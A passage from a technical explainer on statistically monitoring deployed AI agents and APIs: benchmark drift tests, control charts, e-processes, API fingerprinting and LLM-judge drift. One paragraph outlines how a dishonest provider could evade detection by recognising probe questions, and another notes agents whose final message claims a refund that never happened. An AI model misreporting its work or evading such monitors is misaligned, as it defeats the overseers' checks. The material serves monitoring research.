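A drop of four points over 655 task runs means about 26 more failures than expected. The fault can have affected at most three days, or 150 task runs. To cause all 26 failures, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 17 points, to about 41%, which should have stood out on the daily chart. A milder fault combined with bad luck is more plausible. If the fault lowered the pass rate by 10 points for three days, it caused 15 of the failures. The other 11 amount to a drop of 2.2 points over the 505 unaffected task runs, which is one standard error. MarginLab could check this by recalculating without those three days.

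A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is modelled on, objected that 50 tasks run once a day are too few and that much of the movement could be noise. He would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, for a total of 1,500 to 3,000 runs. One of the tracker's developers estimated that the existing 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API. At that rate, the larger design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

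The co-author also listed overloaded servers among the sources of random variation, and several readers objected. If a busy server gives worse answers, customers get those answers too, so the tracker should count them. If the server returns an overload error instead of an answer, the tracker should wait and retry, as a person would, and record the request separately.

### Whether 58% to 54% is more than chance

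If the true pass rate was exactly 58%, the standard error of a rate measured over 655 runs is

√(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 1.93 percentage points.

The 95% threshold is 1.96 times this, or 3.8 points, so a four-point drop just exceeds it. Both percentages are rounded, so the unrounded drop could have been slightly below the threshold.

But 58% was itself a measurement. If it came from a sample of the same size, both samples contribute error, and the standard error of the difference is

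√(0.58 × 0.42/655 + 0.54 × 0.46/655) = 2.74 points.

The threshold rises to 5.4 points, and the drop no longer clears it.

MarginLab appears to have treated the baseline as exact. On its later page, the pass rate for a single day of 50 tasks must change by 13.8 points to count as significant. At a pass rate of 58%, the formula for an exact baseline gives 13.7 points, whereas comparing two samples of 50 would require 19. The page's thresholds for longer windows, 4.8 points at 350 runs and 2.3 at 1,400, are slightly lower than the 5.2 and 2.6 that the exact-baseline formula gives. Treating a baseline as exact is reasonable once it comes from far more runs than the period being tested. Measuring a 58% pass rate with a standard error of one point takes about 2,400 runs, or seven weeks at 50 runs a day.

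### Comparing each task with itself

These calculations assume that each run independently has the same 58% chance of passing. But tasks differ in difficulty, and a tracker that repeats the same tasks can use those differences.

Suppose that of the 50 tasks, Claude Code always solves 20, never solves 12 and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only those 18 tasks vary from day to day. If task i has pass probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of the daily number of passes is

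√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = √(18 × 0.25) = 2.1 tasks,

compared with 3.5 tasks under the coin-toss assumption.

McNemar's test applies this idea to matched results. Match each run in the later period with a run of the same task in the earlier one. Let b be the number of pairs that went from pass to fail, and c the number that went from fail to pass. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Pairs with the same result both times don't affect the test. For 655 pairs and a four-point fall, b − c is about 26. If the result changed in about half the pairs, as the coin-toss assumption predicts, z is 1.5 and the fall isn't significant. In the example with 18 uncertain tasks, the result would change in 18% of pairs and z would be 2.4. The fall is significant if the result changed in fewer than about 27% of pairs. So the January drop may have been significant even with an uncertain baseline, but the headline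 percentages aren't enough to tell without the results for each task.

Pairing tests only whether Claude Code got worse at these 50 tasks, which is usually what a drift monitor needs to detect. Running the same 50 tasks more often doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how well the agent would do on other tasks.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

A single test at the 95% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If only drops count, it is 53%. MarginLab also tests weekly and monthly averages, which raises the chance further, but by less than independent tests would because the windows overlap.

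Factories faced the same problem long before software did, and they use control charts to solve it. An inspector who measures a sample every day wants to stop the machine soon after it goes wrong, without frequent false alarms. Designers of control charts therefore describe a stopping rule by the average time until a false alarm and the average time it takes to detect a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) frames the monitoring of deployed language models in the same way.

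Let Xₜ be the number of tasks passed on day t. Under the coin-toss assumption, Xₜ has a mean of 29 and a standard deviation σ of 3.49 when the pass rate is 58%. If the pass rate falls to 54%, the mean falls to 27.

The oldest design, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, looks at one day at a time. The usual version raises an alarm when

Xₜ < 29 − 3σ = 18.5.

When nothing is wrong, that happens on about one day in 741. After a fall to 54%, it happens on about one day in 131, so the average wait is more than four months. The wait is long because the chart tests each day's result separately, and a two-task shift is small compared with the daily noise.

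An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) remembers earlier days:

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁.

With λ = 0.1, today's result has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the day before's 8.1%. The averaging reduces the standard deviation to σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 0.8 tasks. The alarm line is at 26.8, which is 2.7 of these standard deviations below 29. After the fall, Z settles around 27 and soon dips below the line.

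The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 28 − Xₜ).

The reference value of 28 is halfway between the old average and the lower one the operator wants to detect. While the true rate is 58%, the sum S tends to fall by one task a day, but it can't go below zero, so good days can't build up a negative total that would offset a later decline. If the rate falls to 54%, S rises by one task a day on average. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit H.

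To choose H, an operator can use Siegmund's approximation for the average wait,

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), where b = H/σ + 1.166.

Here Δ is the average daily change in the sum, divided by σ. Δ is −0.287 before the fall and +0.287 after it. With H = 25.5 tasks, the average time to a false alarm is about 740 days, the same as for the Shewhart chart, and the average delay in detecting the fall is about 24 days.

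| Rule, at 50 tasks a day | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay, fall to 54% | Average delay, fall to 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day more than 1.96σ low | 40 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| One day more than 3σ low | 741 days | 131 days | 2.2 days |
| CUSUM with reference 28 and limit 25.5 | about 740 days | 24 days | 3.2 days |

The simple daily test appears to detect faults quickly only because it gives false alarms so often. The three-sigma chart detects severe faults slightly faster than the CUSUM but mild ones far more slowly, which is why many operators run both. An EWMA detects small shifts about as fast as a CUSUM. In January, an average of 54% over 13 days would have raised the CUSUM by about 13 tasks, roughly halfway to its limit.

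Results from the mixture of easy, hard and uncertain tasks described above are less noisy, so a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would detect the fall much sooner, in about 11 days, without extra runs. But if the baseline were wrong and the true rate had been 57% all along, the CUSUM set up for 58% would give a false alarm about every 190 days.

An operator can also run a larger test only when the CUSUM reaches a warning level. By the formula 7.84 × p(1 − p)/d², about 1,200 fresh runs would give an 80% chance of confirming a four-point drop from a well-measured baseline. At $2 to $3 a task, that costs $2,400 to $3,600, which is unreasonable every day but affordable once or twice a year.

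### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

A control chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. A newer family of tests, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed, limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, even if someone checks the results after every task and stops whenever they like.

Start with a stake of 1. After each task, multiply the stake by the probability of the result at a 54% pass rate, divided by its probability at 58%. A pass multiplies the stake by 0.54/0.58 = 0.931 and a failure by 0.46/0.42 = 1.095. If the true rate is still 58%, the expected multiplier is

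0.58 × (0.54/0.58) + 0.42 × (0.46/0.42) = 1,

so on average the bet makes no money. Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process. Ville's inequality says that if it starts at 1 and can't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how many times they check. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this rule to model evaluation, where graders can stop as soon as they have enough evidence.

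If the true rate is 54% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 920 tasks, or 18 days. With the January figures, and the baseline taken as exact, the stake would have ended at about 8, which is some evidence of a decline but well below the 20 needed for an alarm.

This simple version works badly when a decline begins late. The stake shrinks during a healthy period, and after two months at 58% it would typically be below one ten-thousandth. It would have to recover that loss before it could signal a new decline. Opening new bets continually solves this problem, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites such methods under the name e-detectors. The CUSUM works on the same principle. The logarithm of a day's multiplier is 0.162 × (28 − Xₜ), so the CUSUM is this bet on a logarithmic scale, restarted whenever the stake would fall below 1. Restarting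 helps it detect late changes but removes the lifetime limit on false alarms.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which uses the same kind of ratio within a single agent session. A verifier scores the work after each step, and the ratio compares how often failing and successful sessions produce such scores. E-valuator must estimate those frequencies from past sessions, so its guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the calibration sample. A tracker that estimates its 58% from a few hundred runs has the same weakness.

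### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

A benchmark like MarginLab's needs hundreds of coding sessions to detect a small decline. A team that only wants to know whether the model behind an API has changed can use much cheaper signals.

The single-token requests in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* contain only the letter "x", and each returns the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even if nothing has changed, because the other requests that a chip processes at the same time affect the rounding. The method therefore takes N samples on each occasion, averages the log probability of each token, and calculates

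S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ is the average for token i on each occasion. To judge whether S is large, it shuffles the samples between the two occasions many times and counts how often chance alone produces a value at least as large.

The method's developers tested it on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it ranked the altered one more suspicious 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compared the wording of longer answers. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change few users would notice.

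Nobody knows the right answer when testing live services for changes, so the developers set a very high threshold and flagged a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. None of the 37 suspected changes has a confirmed cause. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two didn't reply. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

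*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text of a model's answers. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. At temperature τ, the model picks the first of the two with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), where g is the difference between their scores. If a small change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.01, the probability at τ = 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost undetectable. At τ = 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. For an ordinary prompt with a clear favourite, a low temperature instead hides small changes completely. To find border inputs, the method sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. On most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

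Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a fixed set of ordinary prompts, which they don't have to search for again after each change. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the answers into embeddings. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance between the new answers Y and the baseline answers X,

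2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is the average distance between the two groups less the average spread within each. It adds these up over the prompts and accumulates the evidence from one check to the next with the betting method described above. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline.

In trials on their own server, the monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a lower-precision copy of the same model at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, nearly every check of one provider's copy of the model Kimi K2 set off an alarm in November 2025, while the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable throughout. An alarm in December was confirmed to result from the provider Parasail moving to different hardware after a machine failed.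 Every check reuses the same baseline answers, so an unrepresentative baseline distorts all of them, much as an inaccurate 58% baseline would distort MarginLab's chart.

A change in output does not necessarily mean worse work, so an operator could use a cheap fingerprint to decide when to pay for a large benchmark run. The operator could also run a coding benchmark on a schedule to detect faults in the client, which a test of the model alone would miss.

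A dishonest provider could also try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model could avoid detection. They could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, or mix answers from both models to make the difference harder to see. Fixed probes are the easiest to recognise. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with MarginLab's tasks, but anyone using a tracker that publishes its questions has to trust the provider to be honest.

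### What a fixed set of tasks can't reveal

A probe set doesn't detect changes in what users ask for. If Claude Code's customers started using it mostly for spreadsheets, and it handled spreadsheets badly, MarginLab's chart would stay flat.

It also misses faults that depend on how people work. Each benchmark task starts a new session, but Willison (2026) noted that one Claude Code bug in spring 2026 affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal tests missed this bug too. A tracker that starts all its tasks at the same hour can also miss a fault that occurs only at peak times. Spreading the 50 tasks over the day would cost nothing extra.

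Benchmarks also become less sensitive as models improve. According to CAIS, developers moved to SWE-Bench Pro because the best models were approaching the maximum score on its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, the vendor Morph listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5. Near the maximum, most tasks are so easy for the model that it still passes them after losing some ability. In a standard model of test scores, the chance of passing a task is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a is ability and b is difficulty. By this formula, a loss of ability that lowers a score from 58% to 54% would lower a score of 90% only to about 88.4%. Detecting the smaller drop takes about 2,900 runs instead of 1,200. MarginLab could switch to harder tasks, but it would then need a new baseline.

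Contamination can also hide a decline, because a new model that saw the solutions to some tasks in training may keep reproducing them after a fault has damaged its ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Answers can also leak during the test. Morph reports that in March 2026 the maintainers of one widely used SWE-Bench Pro harness closed an exploit involving the repositories' version history. Closing such a leak lowers scores without any change in the model, so on a daily chart it would look just like degradation. Regularly replacing some of the tasks limits both problems. A new task has no history to compare against, so the operator has to run it alongside the old ones for several weeks before retiring any of them.

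## Scoring live traffic when the requests and the judge also change

Grading a sample of live sessions covers requests that a fixed benchmark like MarginLab's leaves out. The live pass rate can change because users ask for different things, the agent's work changes, or the judge grades differently.

Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* recommends scoring test runs and live traffic with the same metrics, so that teams can attribute a drop in production scores to the agent rather than the measurement. They can do so safely only while the requests and the judge stay the same.

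### Drawing and grading a sample

The team should sample sessions at random after they end, including those that customers abandoned halfway. Sessions with complaints help find faults, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate, because satisfied customers rarely write in.

A random sample contains few sessions of any rare type, so it often makes sense to grade extra ones and then weight the results by each type's share of traffic. Suppose the refund agent handles 9,000 ordinary refunds and 1,000 gift refunds in a week, and the team grades 200 of each. If 95% of the ordinary refunds and 70% of the gift refunds pass, the plain average of the 400 grades is 82.5%. But gift refunds are a tenth of the traffic, so the pass rate for all sessions is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

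The judge needs the whole trace, including the tool results, because an agent's final message can confidently describe a refund that never happened. Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* describes judges that check a session against a list of criteria and report the share that pass. An agent that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90%, even if the one it failed was paying the right person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, object to averages that count minor and serious errors alike. A simple safeguard is to fail any session with a wrong payment, regardless of how it did on the other criteria.

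Cost limits how many sessions a strong judge can grade. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) lists a strong judge at $0.00156 a call and a cheap one at an eighth of that, for items of about 600 tokens. Running the cheap judge on every item and the strong one on 30% of them costs about 43% as much as running the strong one on all of them. An agent's full trace is usually much longer than 600 tokens, so each call would cost more.

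The resulting pass rate can go on the same control charts as a benchmark score, with a separate line for each task type. The team should also store the judge's version and instructions with every grade, so that people can later check whether a jump in the chart coincided with a new judge.

### Answers, tasks and steps

A session can succeed in one sense and fail in another:

| What the refund agent did | Final answer | Task | Steps |
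|---|---|---|---|
| Told the customer correctly that a refund was due, but never issued it | Correct | Not completed | One missing |
| Issued the right refund without checking the customer's identity | Correct | Completed | One missing |
| Issued the right refund, then gave the wrong arrival date | Wrong | Completed | All tool calls correct |

Task completion is often the easiest of these to measure without a judge, since a program can check the payment records for the refund. Checking whether the answer is correct requires a reference, such as the shop's policy. Individual steps are the hardest to grade because several routes may be acceptable.

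Step errors add up over a long session, as misrouted requests did for heavy users of Claude Code. If a session has ten independent steps and each is correct 98% of the time, about 82% of sessions contain no error. That share falls to about 74% if each step is correct 97% of the time. Agents repair some of their mistakes, so the step error rate can change before the task completion rate does.

When a session fails, the first wrong step often causes the later ones. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents both AgentRx, a tool that looks for the "critical failure step" in a session, and a collection of 115 failed sessions annotated by hand. The collection can be used to test whether a tool finds the decisive mistake, but not to measure how often successful sessions contain a skipped check, because it has no successful sessions.

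### Grouping failures: Google's AQuA

Engineers can't tell from a falling pass rate what to fix. Google's Ambient Quality Agent, or AQuA, analyses sessions from a production agent, looks for recurring failures and verifies them. It then investigates their causes in a snapshot of the source code that was deployed. Using a snapshot is sensible because engineers may have edited the instructions since the session, and an explanation based on the current code would then be misleading.

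InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) reports a replay of 32 sessions. After the developers changed the agent's prompts, the number of sessions in which it skipped seat selection fell from 15 to two, and the number in which it omitted dietary preferences fell from seven to zero. An agent can make these mistakes and still complete a booking, so tracking only the completion rate could miss them.

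Both falls are larger than chance would easily produce, but 32 sessions are too few to estimate the remaining failure rates precisely. Two failures in 32 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 21%, and zero in 32 with any rate up to about 11%. The replay is also too small to rule out new problems. If the edited prompts introduced a different fault in 5% of sessions, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in 32. If the developers worked out their changes from the same sessions they replayed, the result shows only that they fixed known cases. A fresh sample of live sessions, drawn after the release, would show whether the fix works more widely.

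Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* suggests grouping failures automatically once there are ten or more. With fewer, a person can just read them.

### Separating a new mix from worse work

Suppose a support agent answers 95% of order-status questions correctly and resolves 65% of billing disputes. In January, 80% of requests are about order status, and the overall success rate is

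0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%.

By June the shop has a tracking page, so fewer people ask where their parcel is, and the two types are equally common. The success rate is now

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% = 80%.

As with December's gift refunds, the agent itself hasn't changed. To check this, the team applies January's shares to June's success rates:

S = Σ P_January(x) · r_June(x),

where r(x) is the success rate on requests of type x. This gives 89% again, so the whole nine-point fall comes from the mix.

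Reweighting can also reveal an improvement. If June's success rates were 96% and 68%, the raw rate would be 82%, well below January's 89%. With January's shares, it would be 90.4%. June's customers would still experience the 82% rate, and the shop would have more unhappy customers than before. The shop should use the raw rate to decide how many people to employ on escalations and the reweighted rate to decide whether to roll back a release.

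In practice each graded session gets a weight equal to its type's old share divided by its new one. Here that is 1.6 for order status and 0.4 for disputes. Uneven weights cost precision. If the June sample has 100 sessions of each type, the usual approximation,

(Σw)²/Σw² = 200²/(100 × 1.6² + 100 × 0.4²) = 147,

says that the 200 grades are worth about 147 from an unweighted sample.

A request type that didn't exist in January has a weight of zero, so the reweighted rate ignores it. The method also corrects only for types the team has recorded. If billing disputes become more complicated while the label "billing dispute" stays the same, the harder cases make it look as though the agent has gotten worse. Finer categories help until each one contains too few sessions to grade.

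### PROXYDRIFT: watching requests without reading them

Both the mix and the weights depend on knowing what people ask, but privacy rules can prevent a company from reading their requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes PROXYDRIFT, Microsoft's system for this problem. It runs in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users, where developers can't inspect the requests.

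After each session, a language model inside the protected environment labels 17 features of the request, such as the user's intent, the subject, the tone and the kind of document wanted. Ordinary code measures four more: length in characters, length in words, language and attached file types. Only these 21 features leave the protected environment. Each day, scheduled jobs count how often each value occurs and how often pairs of values occur together.

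To compare live traffic P with a test set O on one feature, PROXYDRIFT calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance,

d = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ oᵢ log₂(oᵢ/mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and oᵢ. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. It's hard to say whether a distance of, say, 0.18 is large, so the system compares it with chance. It shuffles the test set's shares among the values 50,000 times, averages the resulting distances and calculates

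alignment = max(0, 1 − d/average shuffled distance).

For example, live traffic might be 70% refunds, 20% delivery questions and 10% account changes, while the test set is 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.178. The average distance over all six ways of assigning the test set's shares to the three types is 0.343, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.178/0.343 = 0.48. Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad and scores of at least two thirds good.

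If live traffic is evenly divided among the values, shuffling the test set never changes the distance, so the formula gives an alignment of zero even for a test set that is almost identical to the traffic. Operators who use this method should also check the raw distance.

The overall score is a weighted average of the 21 alignments. Experts decide how much each feature matters, and the system reduces the weight of features that duplicate earlier ones, such as length in words, which largely duplicates length in characters.

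PROXYDRIFT also writes new test requests. It links the features of a request in a tree, joining the most strongly related ones, and draws each value according to how often it occurs with the value already drawn for the linked feature. This avoids the odd combinations that choosing each feature separately would produce, such as a legal document in a casual tone. A language model then turns the chosen values into a request.

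The existing hand-made test set for creating Excel files had an alignment of 0.284 with a week of traffic from April 2026, while a synthetic set of about 1,000 forms scored 0.917. A simpler set that ignored the links between features scored almost as high, at 0.897, because the score examines one feature at a time. For the same reason, the score would barely change if the same values began to occur in new combinations in live traffic.

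On a judge's scale of 1 to 5, the Excel agent scored lower on the synthetic set than on the old one, with 3.71 instead of 4.29 for accuracy and 3.44 instead of 3.85 for reliability. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but the sets differ in more than their mix of requests, because a language model wrote the synthetic one. In a separate check, another model correctly told human requests from synthetic ones 54% of the time, which is close to guessing, and 65% of the time when given hints about what to look for.

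The test set used for these results also never matched the traffic closely, because its makers wanted to cover the product's functions. The comparison shows that PROXYDRIFT can detect a mismatch, but not how early it would detect a gradual change in what users want.

The features have helped to find at least one fault. Microsoft compared thumbs-down rates for questions about Excel files and found somewhat higher rates for questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the usual level. Engineers investigated and found that the software had been dropping some of this information to save space in the model's context. They restored several kinds, including formulas and filter settings, and retried five failed questions in each category. Three of the formula questions now succeeded, as did two each for filters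 and cell styling and one for charts. Twenty retries are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the missing information was a real defect.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the rate

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and fails 80% of bad work. Statisticians call the first figure sensitivity, q₁, and the second specificity, q₀. If the true share of good work is θ, the judge reports a pass rate of

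p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. With true quality at 80%, the judge passes 0.9 × 80% = 72% of sessions correctly and another 0.2 × 20% = 4% by mistake, so the chart reads 76%. The table adds a second judge that fails only 60% of bad work:

| True quality | Reading if the judge fails 80% of bad work | Reading if it fails 60% |
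|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 70% | 69% | 75% |

With the first judge, a fall in quality from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 76% to 69%. The judge's errors multiply every change in quality by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.7 here, so detecting this fall takes more than twice as many grades as it would with a perfect judge.

If the judge becomes more lenient and the agent stays the same, the score rises from 76% to 80%, and the team may think the agent has improved. In the worst case, quality falls by ten points while the judge becomes more lenient, and the score only moves from 76% to 75%.

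A team that knows q₀ and q₁ can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For a reading of 76%, this gives 0.56/0.7 = 80%. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. To use it, the team needs a calibration sample graded by people, from which it can estimate the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the result and a way to divide the human grading that makes the interval as short as possible.

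The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. It estimated the judge's sensitivity at 61 out of 70 and its specificity at 91 out of 94, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The study acknowledges that some of those pairs were of a kind missing from the calibration sample, and that it assumed constant error rates without testing that assumption.

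An outdated correction can make the estimate less accurate than the raw reading. If the judge's specificity has fallen to 60% but the team still uses 80%, the correction turns a reading of 80% into 0.60/0.7, or 86%, even though true quality is 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge. If a judge passes 60% of good work and fails 60% of bad work, the denominator is 0.2, so a two-point error in the reading becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

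### How much judges change between versions

Teams often replace judges, partly because providers keep releasing new models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counts five versions of Anthropic's Opus between February and September 2026, and recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each version.

Newer judges are not always stricter than older ones, although people commonly expect them to be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but on a larger pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

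That average was near zero because Gemma 4 was much harsher than its predecessor on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, and the two changes largely cancelled out. No single adjustment to the scores can correct both.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few would have had little reason to doubt the scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model could still separate good work from bad on a set of code reviews. A team therefore has to test a new judge on the kind of task the team will use it for, with the team's own prompt.

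In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), five changes of judge version shifted the marks on Brazilian exam essays by between −133 and +125 points. Marks rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The paper had predicted "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes but its agreement with the reference marks does not. That prediction failed, because agreement changed clearly in four of the five cases.

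Upgrading the judge model does not reliably improve its grading. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next gave a robust gain in accuracy. Combining repeated verdicts from the same judge added little when its errors were correlated, because a judge that overlooks a missing identity check will probably overlook it every time.

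### Pinning the judge and rerunning frozen sessions

The first remedy is to pin the judge by requesting a specific dated version instead of a name that the provider may point at a newer model. The team should also keep the judge's prompt and settings fixed. Pinning prevents planned version changes, but a serving fault like those at Anthropic in August 2025 could still affect a pinned judge.

Pinned judges also give different verdicts when rerun on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet on the benchmark Arena-Hard. About 5% of verdicts flipped with one version and 4% with the other. Switching from one version to the other reordered about five of the 45 pairs of models in the ranking. For a monitor, random flips at a steady rate matter less than a version change, because they make the pass rate noisier without pushing it up or down over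 time.

Providers eventually retire old versions, so every team has to change its judge at some point. The safest way is to grade the same sessions with both judges before the switch. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on items of known quality, with three checks in order:

1. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, don't use it.
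2. If the two versions rank the items more differently than either version does when rerun, keep the old judge or rescore the old work with the new one.
3. If more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them unchanged on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The audit found a shift that needed adjusting. On a larger pool, the newer version was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on 33% of proposals. The adjustment cut this to 19%, which is still a lot of changed verdicts.

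Detecting an unannounced change in the judge requires a check that runs all the time. Li keeps a frozen set of human-graded items and has the current judge regrade one of them at regular intervals. Because the items and their human grades stay fixed, a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. For an agent, each frozen session should include the documents the agent retrieved, so that a later change in the index isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.

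Li tested this on chatbot answers by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly. With 200 frozen items, and one regraded for every five live items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 live items. With 50 frozen items, and one regraded for every 20 live items, it detected the switch in only four runs. On summaries of online posts, the monitor detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set.

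A stricter judge lowers the live scores, which sets off the alarm for the product. Li's rule is to wait for a set number of further items before attributing the drop to the product, in case the alarm for the judge also goes off. With a wait of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the drop to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. In a simulated test with too few regradings and a short wait, it wrongly attributed most of the judge changes to the product.

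When both alarms sound, the rule is to treat the judge as the cause, even if the product got worse at the same time. The team then has to regrade recent sessions with the old judge, or have people grade some, before it can rule out a real decline.

### Adding a few human grades

A frozen set can't detect every way a judge goes wrong. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the grading policy that people intend, and notes that new kinds of cases or a new policy can cause it. If gift refunds become common and the judge is bad at grading them, its results on last year's frozen sessions will still look normal, so people also have to grade some current sessions.

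These human grades can correct the judge's pass rate directly. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 sessions and passes 80%. People grade a random 200 of them. In that subset the judge also passes 80%, but the people pass only 70%. The estimate for all the sessions is

80% + (70% − 80%) = 70%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ that it chooses to minimise the error:

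estimate = human rate in the subset + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the subset).

If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that first models how often people pass work with each judge score, then uses the human-graded cases to correct the average.

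The gain depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose true quality is 80%, and take the judge that passes 90% of good work and fails 80% of bad work. An estimate from 200 human grades alone has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Adding 2,000 judge grades reduces it to about 2.2 points, the same as having about 330 human grades. Saving about 130 human grades is worthwhile, but it is a small gain for a team that hoped to stop human grading altogether.

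*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains the practical difference between the 1978 correction and a prediction-powered estimate. With the correction, a team can reuse the judge's estimated error rates for months, and for several agents, as long as those rates stay constant. A prediction-powered estimate needs human grades from the particular sessions it measures, so people have to grade sessions every period, but a new judge or a new mix of requests doesn't bias it.

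Anyone grading sessions by hand also has to look at why they failed. The judge may have applied an old refund policy, or a criterion may mark down an acceptable route to the right result. Microsoft's *Evaluation triage pattern* recommends that if 80% or more of the failures come from the evaluation setup, the team should fix the evaluation before changing the agent any further.

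## Whether stated confidence still matches success: from hospital risk scores to agents

A pass rate describes a whole week of sessions, but an operator must also decide which individual tasks a person should check. The operator can give each task a confidence score, an estimate of the agent's chance of success, and let the agent act alone when the score is high enough. This is safe only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the tasks rated at 80% succeed. Calibration can drift too, and medical researchers measured this drift years before language-model agents existed.

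### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

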